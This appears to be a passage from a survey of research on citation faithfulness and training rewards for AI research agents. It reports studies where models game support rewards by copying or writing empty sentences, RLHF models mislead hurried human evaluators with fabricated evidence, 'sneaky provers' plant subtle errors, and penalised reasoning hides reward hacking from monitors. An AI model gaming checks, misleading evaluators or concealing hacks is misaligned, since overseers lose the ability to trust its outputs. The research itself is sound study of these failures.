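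Hirsch and colleagues then traced errors in the final reports to their origin. In AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% to the orchestrator, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also makes this result more likely, because it starts from the finished report and stops at the first agent found to have made an error. If the researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

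In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, nearly all of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, including some citations to the system's internal notes instead of a source. TrajectoryKit ran every agent on a small open model, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that didn't contain it.

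Hirsch and colleagues made two changes to AI-Q that seemed to help, neither of which involved retraining. They gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes and, separately, told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction, while a separate report-quality score hardly changed. The standard error of each recall figure is 3 to 4 points, so the gain in recall could be due to chance. The gain in precision from using extracts is better supported.

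GPT-5 mini was the judge in these tests. On 50 sentences, it chose from six labels and matched the final human label 76% of the time. The large differences between agents should hold despite that error rate, but small ones may not.

### Citations attached after the fact

The audits described so far don't test for after-the-fact citation, since a source can support a claim even if the model didn't draw the claim from it. Researchers test for it by changing the model's input.

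Khan and Bhuyan did this with a planting test, adapted from one by Wallat and colleagues:

1. A model receives a question and five passages, and answers with exactly one citation per sentence.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer and adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
3. The model answers again, with the same instructions and the altered passage.
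4. The program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

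A citation could also change for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so the test needs a control in which the program removes them. In the main version, removing them restores the original passages exactly. The model always picks its most likely next token, so it repeats its first answer, which did not cite the passage where the words had been planted for that sentence. The control rate is therefore zero, and Khan and Bhuyan can attribute any change to the planted words.

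Another version shows how results can mislead without a control. The program planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation of that passage. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage in 100% of cases, because the program had picked it from the passages already cited. The 79% to 90% rate with the planted words therefore does not show after-the-fact citation.

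The abstract of Khan and Bhuyan's paper reports that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. That is the share of citations that moved to a passage with planted words on two of the three Wikipedia datasets; on the third, it was about one in eleven. The test measures how easily matching words attract a citation, not how many citations in ordinary reports are added after the fact. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited the altered passage because it was following instructions, since it was told to answer from the passages and the altered one does contain some of the answer's words.

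Evidence from inside a model also supports this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied a model that answers from retrieved passages. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, they found that the model's choice to add a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

### Whether rewarding correct answers changes how agents cite

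In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan used the planting test to compare three search agents with the model they came from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other groups had trained the agents, called Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with RLVR to search for information and answer correctly. The table shows how often a citation moved to the passage with the planted words:

| Dataset | Before RLVR | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
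|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

R-Search was 3.0 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth, the only statistically significant difference in twelve comparisons with that model. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it would probably have found a large improvement but could easily have missed a small one.

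The rewards gave little reason to expect an improvement. All three agents received reward for a final answer that matched the reference, and R-Search also received some for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on where a claim came from, so an agent that cited the wrong passage received as much as one that cited the right one. On this evidence, RLVR neither encourages nor discourages after-the-fact citation, with R-Search as a possible exception.

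The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The agents differ from the original model in both training method and the search data they trained on, and no version was trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searching so that every model saw the same five passages. The agents had learned to search in several rounds, so being given fixed passages was unfamiliar. This may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. An agent that chooses its own searches might cite differently, because it could look for a source before committing to an answer.

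## Rewards for supported and cited sentences

The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested received no reward for citing the right passage, so an obvious fix is to reward support directly. A checker, usually a small language model, compares each sentence of an answer with the passages the model was given, and the reward is the share of sentences that the passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that models learn to exploit this reward. A sentence copied from the passages almost always passes, so a model can raise its score by copying more and writing less.

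### Why copying raises the reward

In their experiments, a model answers a question from up to five retrieved passages. The checker estimates the probability that the passages support a sentence, and 0.5 or more counts as support. A sentence is "copied" if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Otherwise it is "authored". The reward can then be written as

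R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepts 98% of copied sentences and 90% of authored ones. If the model raises the copied share from 0.4 to 0.7, its reward rises from 0.932 to 0.956, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable than before.

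Sentences that a model copies from a source contain fewer errors than those it writes itself. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Human labels on another dataset, RAGTruth, also show a gap, with error rates of 12.2% for self-written sentences and 1.9% for copied ones. The checker is therefore right to accept most copied sentences. But their reliability comes from the source, so they are not evidence that the model can report a finding accurately in its own words.

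Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, first alone and then with two common defences. The table gives the results on ASQA. "Empty" sentences are authored sentences that the checker accepts even when it sees only the question, and exact match is the share of the reference answers that appear in the response:

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
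|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward, copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the support reward alone, the model nearly reached the maximum score, but its answers shrank to about one sentence and lost much of their content. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying explains only part of the increase in reward. At the acceptance rates measured before training, copying every sentence would have raised the reward to only about 96, so the model must also have become more selective about what it said.

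Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of 99.8 in an even easier way. It answered questions about songs with sentences such as "A song was released." and hardly copied. Its exact match was 0.5%.

### Two defences and what they shift

The KL penalty, also used in preference training, penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04, which multiplies the odds of one answer relative to another by about 12 if its reward is 0.1 higher. The penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter, refusals more than doubled and more sentences were empty. A larger β would reduce these side effects only by weakening the reward's overall effect.

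The copy penalty subtracts a small amount for each copied word, set so that a copied sentence earns no more than one in the model's own words. The penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, apparently because the checker often accepts a statement that the passages don't contain the answer. Pham and colleagues trained four models with this penalty and tested them on five datasets. A judge found that 47% of all the models' refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

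A reward for support therefore improves sourcing only if the checker compares the sentence with the source and the model has no easier way to raise its score. Sahoo and Shenk's legal reward counted citations without looking up any cases. The support reward does check sentences against sources, but the model can still raise its score in an easier way, much as a model could satisfy some confidence rewards by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

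### Crediting only what the model writes

Pham and colleagues' alternative is **Authored-Sentence Credit** (ASC), which gives each sentence its own credit. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. **Copying.** Less than half of the sentence is copied from the passages.
2. **Emptiness.** The checker does not accept the sentence when given only the question.
3. **Support.** The checker accepts the sentence when given the passages.

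The credit for a sentence is 1 − ln p / ln 0.5 when the checker's confidence p is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. A sentence at p = 0.75 gets 0.58 and one at p = 0.99 gets 0.99, so the model gets more reward for writing sentences that the checker accepts with little doubt.

ASC also compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers. GRPO normally gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage (how strongly training reinforces or discourages that sentence), based on the whole answer's score.

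Suppose a group has two answers. The first has two well-supported authored sentences and a copied one, so its support reward is 1. The second has two well-supported authored sentences and an unsupported one, so its reward is 2/3. If the checker is certain about every supported sentence, the advantages are:

| Sentences | Whole-answer comparison | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, two supported and authored | +1 | +0.7 |
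| First answer, one copied | +1 | −1.4 |
| Second answer, two supported and authored | −1 | +0.7 |
| Second answer, one unsupported | −1 | −1.4 |

The whole-answer method reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good ones. In samples from untrained models, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected, close to the 75.5% for well-supported authored sentences. Under ASC, a sentence that fails any test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence earns credit.

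Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama models and tested each on five datasets, three of which they had not used in training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the averages over the five datasets were:

| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 4.9% |
| Support reward, KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 23.3% |
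| Support reward, copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 79.7% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty had the lowest error rate because the model's output contained few claims that could be wrong. ASC was the only method that both reduced errors and increased supported content in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each part of ASC seems to matter. For example, without the emptiness test, the error rate on ExpertQA, one of the unfamiliar datasets, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

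The improvement in the error rate is more trustworthy than the rate itself. The judge that measured errors counted a sentence as unsupported only if its probability of "Yes" was below about four in ten billion, a cut-off that Pham and colleagues chose to match human labels. On ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations, this judge rejected 6.0% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences before ASC, while another checker rejected 29.1%. After ASC, the figures were 3.4% and 21.2%. In a sample of Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences on ELI5, human annotators found 33.2% unsupported before ASC and 24.8% after, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction according to the judge was 38% on the same model and dataset.

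### What sentence credit leaves to the checker

The copying test detects only identical words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. When Pham and colleagues divided authored sentences into three groups by their similarity to the passages, the checker accepted 91% of the most similar group and 75% of the least similar. ASC therefore still gives a model some reason to rephrase one passage lightly instead of combining several. The models don't seem to have done this much, since near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations, but they had at most nine billion parameters and trained for only one pass through the data.

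ASC's effect on refusals is a clearer weakness. Before training, most of the models' refusals were on questions that the passages didn't answer. After ASC, the models answered most of those questions. Their error rate on them was only 5.5%, but the judge usually preferred the refusal, and a reader looking for an answer probably would too. ASC gives no credit for saying that the evidence is missing, so it can discourage justified abstention.

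The experiment also measures only whether sentences are supported, not whether they are cited correctly. Models were told not to write citation markers, and the checker accepted a sentence if any of the passages supported it. A model could therefore do well on this test and still cite the wrong sources when required to cite.

Copying can be useful, because a reader who wants to check a claim may prefer an exact quotation to a paraphrase. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary support reward suits applications that need quotations. The problem in their first experiment was that the model stopped answering the question properly and didn't mark the copied words as quotations.

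### Rewarding a chain of cited facts

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that involves citations, for search agents that answer questions with several linked parts. An agent can sometimes guess the answer to such a question from one or two clues and ignore the rest, and an ordinary right-or-wrong reward can't detect this.

Consider an invented question: which university employed the author of a reminder trial at a clinic founded in 1962? Before training, a language model breaks the question into statements with blanks for the unknown names:

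- The clinic opened in 1962.
- The trial took place at the clinic.
- The author wrote up the trial.
- The author worked at the university.

These statements form a rubric, or list of criteria, for the agent's final response. A judge applies it in three steps:

1. **Identify the names.** The judge looks for the name of the clinic, trial, author and university in the response. A statement drops out if any of its names is missing.
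2. **Check the citations.** The judge fills in the names and checks whether the cited pages support each statement.
3. **Check the connections.** A supported statement counts only if other supported statements link it to the final answer.

Suppose the cited pages support every statement except that the trial took place at the clinic. Three of the four statements are supported, but the clinic's founding date is no longer linked to the university, so that statement doesn't count and the score is 2/4. Without the third step, the agent could name any clinic founded in 1962, cite a page about it and earn credit. When Zhang and colleagues removed the step, agents learned to do this, and accuracy fell on all four of their benchmarks. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages, to prevent agents from citing everything they find.

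Only correct answers can earn the rubric reward, which makes up 30% of the total. A correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1 in total, depending on how its rubric score compares with the best in its group, and a wrong answer earns nothing, however well cited. When Zhang and colleagues gave rubric rewards to wrong answers too, accuracy dropped sharply, because training sometimes reinforced wrong answers when few in the group were right.

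The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent. The first three columns come from questions in BrowseComp, a difficult web-search benchmark, that all three versions of the agent answered correctly. These questions had an average of 10.1 statements each. The last two columns give accuracy on BrowseComp with the amount of text allowed in training and with twice as much:

| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported | Supported and connected | Accuracy, training limit | Accuracy, double limit |
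|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Then correct answers | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Then correct answers and rubric | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 17.9% | 24.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers slightly reduced the number of statements that the agent backed with cited pages. Khan and Bhuyan found no clear change in after-the-fact citation from rewards of this kind, so the reduction is some of the more direct evidence that such rewards can reduce sourcing. But it comes from a subset of questions, and the difference is less than one statement in ten.

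The rubric reward reversed the decline, but about half of the statements still lacked a complete chain of evidence. The judge checks each statement against all the cited pages together, so an agent isn't penalized for citing the wrong page if another cited page supports the fact. Claims outside the rubric go unchecked. The judge seems fairly reliable, agreeing with human assessments on 95.1% of 164 statements, though these came from only ten responses.

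A larger obstacle for research writing is that the method needs questions built from a known chain of facts, and a request for a literature review doesn't specify which facts the answer must contain. Agents trained with the rubric reward wrote higher-scoring reports on *DeepResearch Bench* (42.0, compared with 39.3 for the agent trained only on correct answers), but those scores measure qualities such as coverage and readability, not whether the citations support the text.

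### Paying for the form of citations

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an agent to write full reports, with a reward that covers every claim. Half of the total reward depends on a rubric about the report's content. Citation quality makes up a fifth, and the rest depends on the output format and the number of searches. The citation part is

citation reward = 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × format

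For F1, a judge reads each cited claim with its source. It gives a recall score of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and a precision score of 1 if the source is relevant and 0 if not. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a partly supported claim with a relevant source scores 0.67. A factual claim without a citation scores 0. F1 is the average score over all claims.

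The format term doesn't depend on support. It is

format = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

- v is the share of citations that point to something the agent actually retrieved.
- m is the share of cited passages in the report that are long enough to be meaningful, with at least four words and 18 characters.
- d measures how widely and evenly the citations are spread through the report.
- n is the number of different sources cited divided by six, up to a maximum of 1.

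The first factor is useful because it removes the reward for inventing sources. The last two have little to do with whether a claim is well sourced. A report that correctly cites one retrieved source for every claim gets a citation reward of about 0.9, and adding five more suitable sources can raise it to 1. A report that cites six retrieved sources, none of which supports its claims, can still get 0.4.

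Citations also earn a little through the format reward, which checks that the report contains them. In total, citations and their support can contribute 0.24 to the overall reward, and half of that depends on a judge's view of which claims have or need support. An agent can earn the other half by spreading retrieved but irrelevant sources evenly through its report, which only makes the report look scholarly. This incentive is much weaker than the one in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, because the content rubric contributes far more to the reward than citations do.

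A second problem is that the judge's instructions limit the top grade to claims where most of the information is supported and the wording is "almost identical" to the source's. A good paraphrase could therefore score lower than a copied sentence, and a claim with one wrong detail might still count as fully supported. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that a model could learn to exploit this, but Zhu and colleagues did not report how much their agent copied.

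During training, citation precision rose from 83.9% to 91.5% and recall from 61.4% to 72.2% on a benchmark of scientific questions with its own grading method. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version without the citation reward, so the improvement could have come partly from the content rubric, whose factual criteria include supporting evidence.

They tested how much that evidence helps by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. A judge using rubrics built from collected evidence scored the original report higher than the altered one in 93.9% of cases, compared with 86.8% for rubrics that a model wrote after running a search on the question.

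### Factual precision in long answers without sources

Some training aims to make a model's long answers accurate even when it writes them without sources. The usual approach splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence on each claim and rewards precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues explain in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) why this favours short answers. An answer that makes a single claim, which is correct, has a precision of 100%, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 has 90%, although most readers would learn far more from the second.

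Counting correct claims as well doesn't fully solve the problem. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one of their early models replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and accurate but mostly irrelevant. Their full reward therefore has three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer is better than the original model's, otherwise 0)

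F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality, as judged by a language model. With a natural logarithm and λ = 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims raises the reward about as much as a gain of seven percentage points in precision. With λ = 0.01, doubling it raises the reward less than a gain of one percentage point would.

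The table shows what happened when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations. The last column is the share of comparisons in which another judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
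| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims was the least preferred, because its answers were full of true but less relevant statements. The relevance term did the most to prevent this. The paper's main results, a 23-point increase in precision and 23% more supported claims, come from the version with no detail term.

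Rewarding precision alone did not reduce the number of supported claims here, although that is the usual concern. One reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which gives an answer with a single correct claim a score of only 0.5, so very short answers no longer do best. The model did tend toward shorter answers in an earlier training stage, when it imitated the most precise of ten sampled answers. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

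Other researchers have not yet reproduced the full benefit. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated the method with fewer training steps (400). Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on another set of questions, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and answers became less detailed. The shorter training may explain much of the difference.

A count of supported claims also doesn't measure whether an answer includes the most important facts. For evaluation, *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures how many facts from a reference list an answer covers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts as part of a training reward. A checklist removes the benefit of adding unrelated facts, but a person or model has to decide beforehand what a good answer should contain.

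### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler reward. A language model checks the whole answer against retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Adding true but irrelevant facts can't make up for an error, and each extra claim risks losing the whole reward.

On biographies, this training cut the average number of claims Qwen3-8B made from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the claims it dropped were mostly false. In short-answer tests the model also abstained more, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns full reward. Another version, trained on a continuous score for the share of supported claims, had a similar error rate in long answers but increasingly made general statements that were trivially true.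 Its score on a test of overall answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing version scored 53.9.

A third version rewarded answers based on a language model judge's rating of their overall quality, without asking the judge to check facts against sources. This raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

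A model can still easily get a high score under the all-or-nothing reward by saying very little. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model gave short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this, so the method's success depends on how closely training keeps the model to its original behaviour.

The checker also tests only for contradictions, a lower standard than support. It has excerpts from at most ten web pages for each training question, and a claim that none of them mentions can pass. Few web pages would contradict a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, so a fabricated reference could earn the same reward as a real one.

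## How training affects the work of checking a text

A text is easy to check if readers with limited time usually judge its claims correctly and quickly. Readers can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, and approval ratings don't distinguish these errors from correct judgments. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true and readers accept 60. At least 10 of the accepted claims must then be false. If training raises acceptance to 80 without making more of the claims true, at least 30 of the accepted claims must be false.

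### Preference training and readers' verdicts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported an effect of this kind. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.) They trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge the output before and after:

- **Story questions.** The model chose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
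- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on tests of their own.

For the story questions, Wen and colleagues took the reward from a model that imitated human judgments. One version learned from judgments of arguments about such stories, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This resembled how people checked programs, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

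| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of story arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the reward in the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Their effort didn't drop, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds instead of 540).

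The trained models' wrong answers were more consistent and came with more convincing evidence. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

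Two other papers report similar findings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while unverified claims became more common. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by GPT-4o changed how plausible people found an answer.

### A challenge to the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code and finds that the story models had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given any of the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right, and training could improve only that. In the paper's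 rerun of the experiment, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

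The researchers did not repeat the human test, so the new model's wrong answers might still have misled people. They also reran only one of the three set-ups. In programming, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became hard to read.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check every answer against a long document. They also say that shortened inputs are common in training software. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

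The human results still show that rewarding a model for persuasive arguments can make people worse at judging its answers, but they don't show that preference training usually has this effect. Whether the judge can see the evidence seems to matter a great deal. Someone who compares two literature reviews without opening the references is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the story.

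### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model at OpenAI to write solutions that people could check easily. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and gave models three roles:

- The **verifier**, a much smaller model, scores how likely a solution is to be correct.
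- The **helpful prover** tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The **sneaky prover** tries to write wrong solutions that convince it. It is the same model as the helpful prover with different instructions.

Training ran in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised both roles by reinforcement learning against that verifier.
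3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and restarted both models from their original versions.

The verifier thus learned from the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers, and sneaky provers needed more and more training to find new ones. In one late example, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky prover gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons, and concluded that each flatmate owes $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75. Every other step follows correctly, so a reader has to redo the division to find the error.

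The reward depends on S, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the group of solutions to the same problem:

| Helpful prover's solution | S above zero | S zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +S | −1 |
| Wrong | −S | −1 |

For the sneaky prover, the signs in the middle column are reversed. The helpful prover loses 1 point for a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average, but only 0.3 for a wrong one with S = 0.3. Kirchner and colleagues gave convincingness priority over correctness because a version with the opposite priority trained less well. This choice may explain some of the method's loss of accuracy.

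In the human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution and gave about 16,000 verdicts. When training rewarded only correct answers, people became slower and less accurate at judging the solutions. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round, and finished at about their level with the original model's solutions.

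A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, more than the original model but fewer than the 80% solved by the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a **legibility tax**. They also report that ten people in a pilot study found the sneaky prover's later errors harder to spot, but the participants saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

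The method also depended on the gap in training compute between the models. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could explain it. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver only for correctness. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' original one. The translator's solutions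 also tended to become shorter and more structured.

Their result shows that a rewrite can preserve accuracy, but they didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check. Their comparison probably exaggerates the tax, since the 22.3% model couldn't reason before writing its proof. The translator must also justify the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and its explanation may not reflect how the solver reached that answer. This matters little in a proof, because readers can check each step, but in a literature review it would resemble adding citations after the claims were written.

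Separating the two also avoids putting pressure on a model's working notes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty cut terms related to reward hacking by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

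Kim and Lee's experiment also used school mathematics. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a different extension, called Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the model about each answer during use. This still requires a precise procedure for recognising a correct answer, which nobody has for a literature review. Planted errors might substitute for that procedure. A sneaky prover could alter facts in a report, as Zhu and colleagues did to test their rubrics, and a small verifier with access to the sources could learn to find the altered facts.

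### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians have a much more reliable verifier in Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. A reader doesn't need to trust the author or follow the argument, because the kernel rejects a proof with an invalid step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a broad range of new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with Lean versions of proofs. Later that month, it released a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about waves. The proof also settles the long-standing Kakeya conjecture.

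The reader still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the prose. Naskręcki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*, warns that a green checkmark can certify the wrong theorem. For example, if a formal statement accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it, because no such number exists. Definitions also need checking, because a theorem about "smooth" spaces depends on how its author defined "smooth" in Lean. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes one aid to checking, translating the formal statement back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original.

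In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. One exception refutes the conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying manuscripts go further and claim that infinitely many exceptions exist. "Checked in Lean" therefore applies to only some of the manuscripts' claims, much as a citation at the end of a paragraph may support only its last sentence.

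A checked proof can also be hard to understand. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Lean also doesn't check claims in the surrounding text, such as who first posed a problem or which earlier paper contains a related result. In most fields, it can't check even the central claims. A program can recompute a 38% fall in missed appointments from a clinic's data, but it can't check whether the clinic recorded the appointments properly.

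### How many citations a reader needs to check

Without such a verifier, readers have to open the sources. In a test by Rao and colleagues, Google's research agent gave an average of 113 links per report. Checking them all at three minutes each would take 5 hours and 39 minutes.

A random sample takes less time but leaves some uncertainty. If a share p of citations is faulty, the chance of finding no fault in n random checks is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the fault rate with 95% confidence:

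p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Citations checked, all sound | Time at three minutes each | Upper bound on the fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 minutes | 45% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 26% |
| 20 | 1 hour | 14% |
| 59 | 2 hours 57 minutes | 5% |

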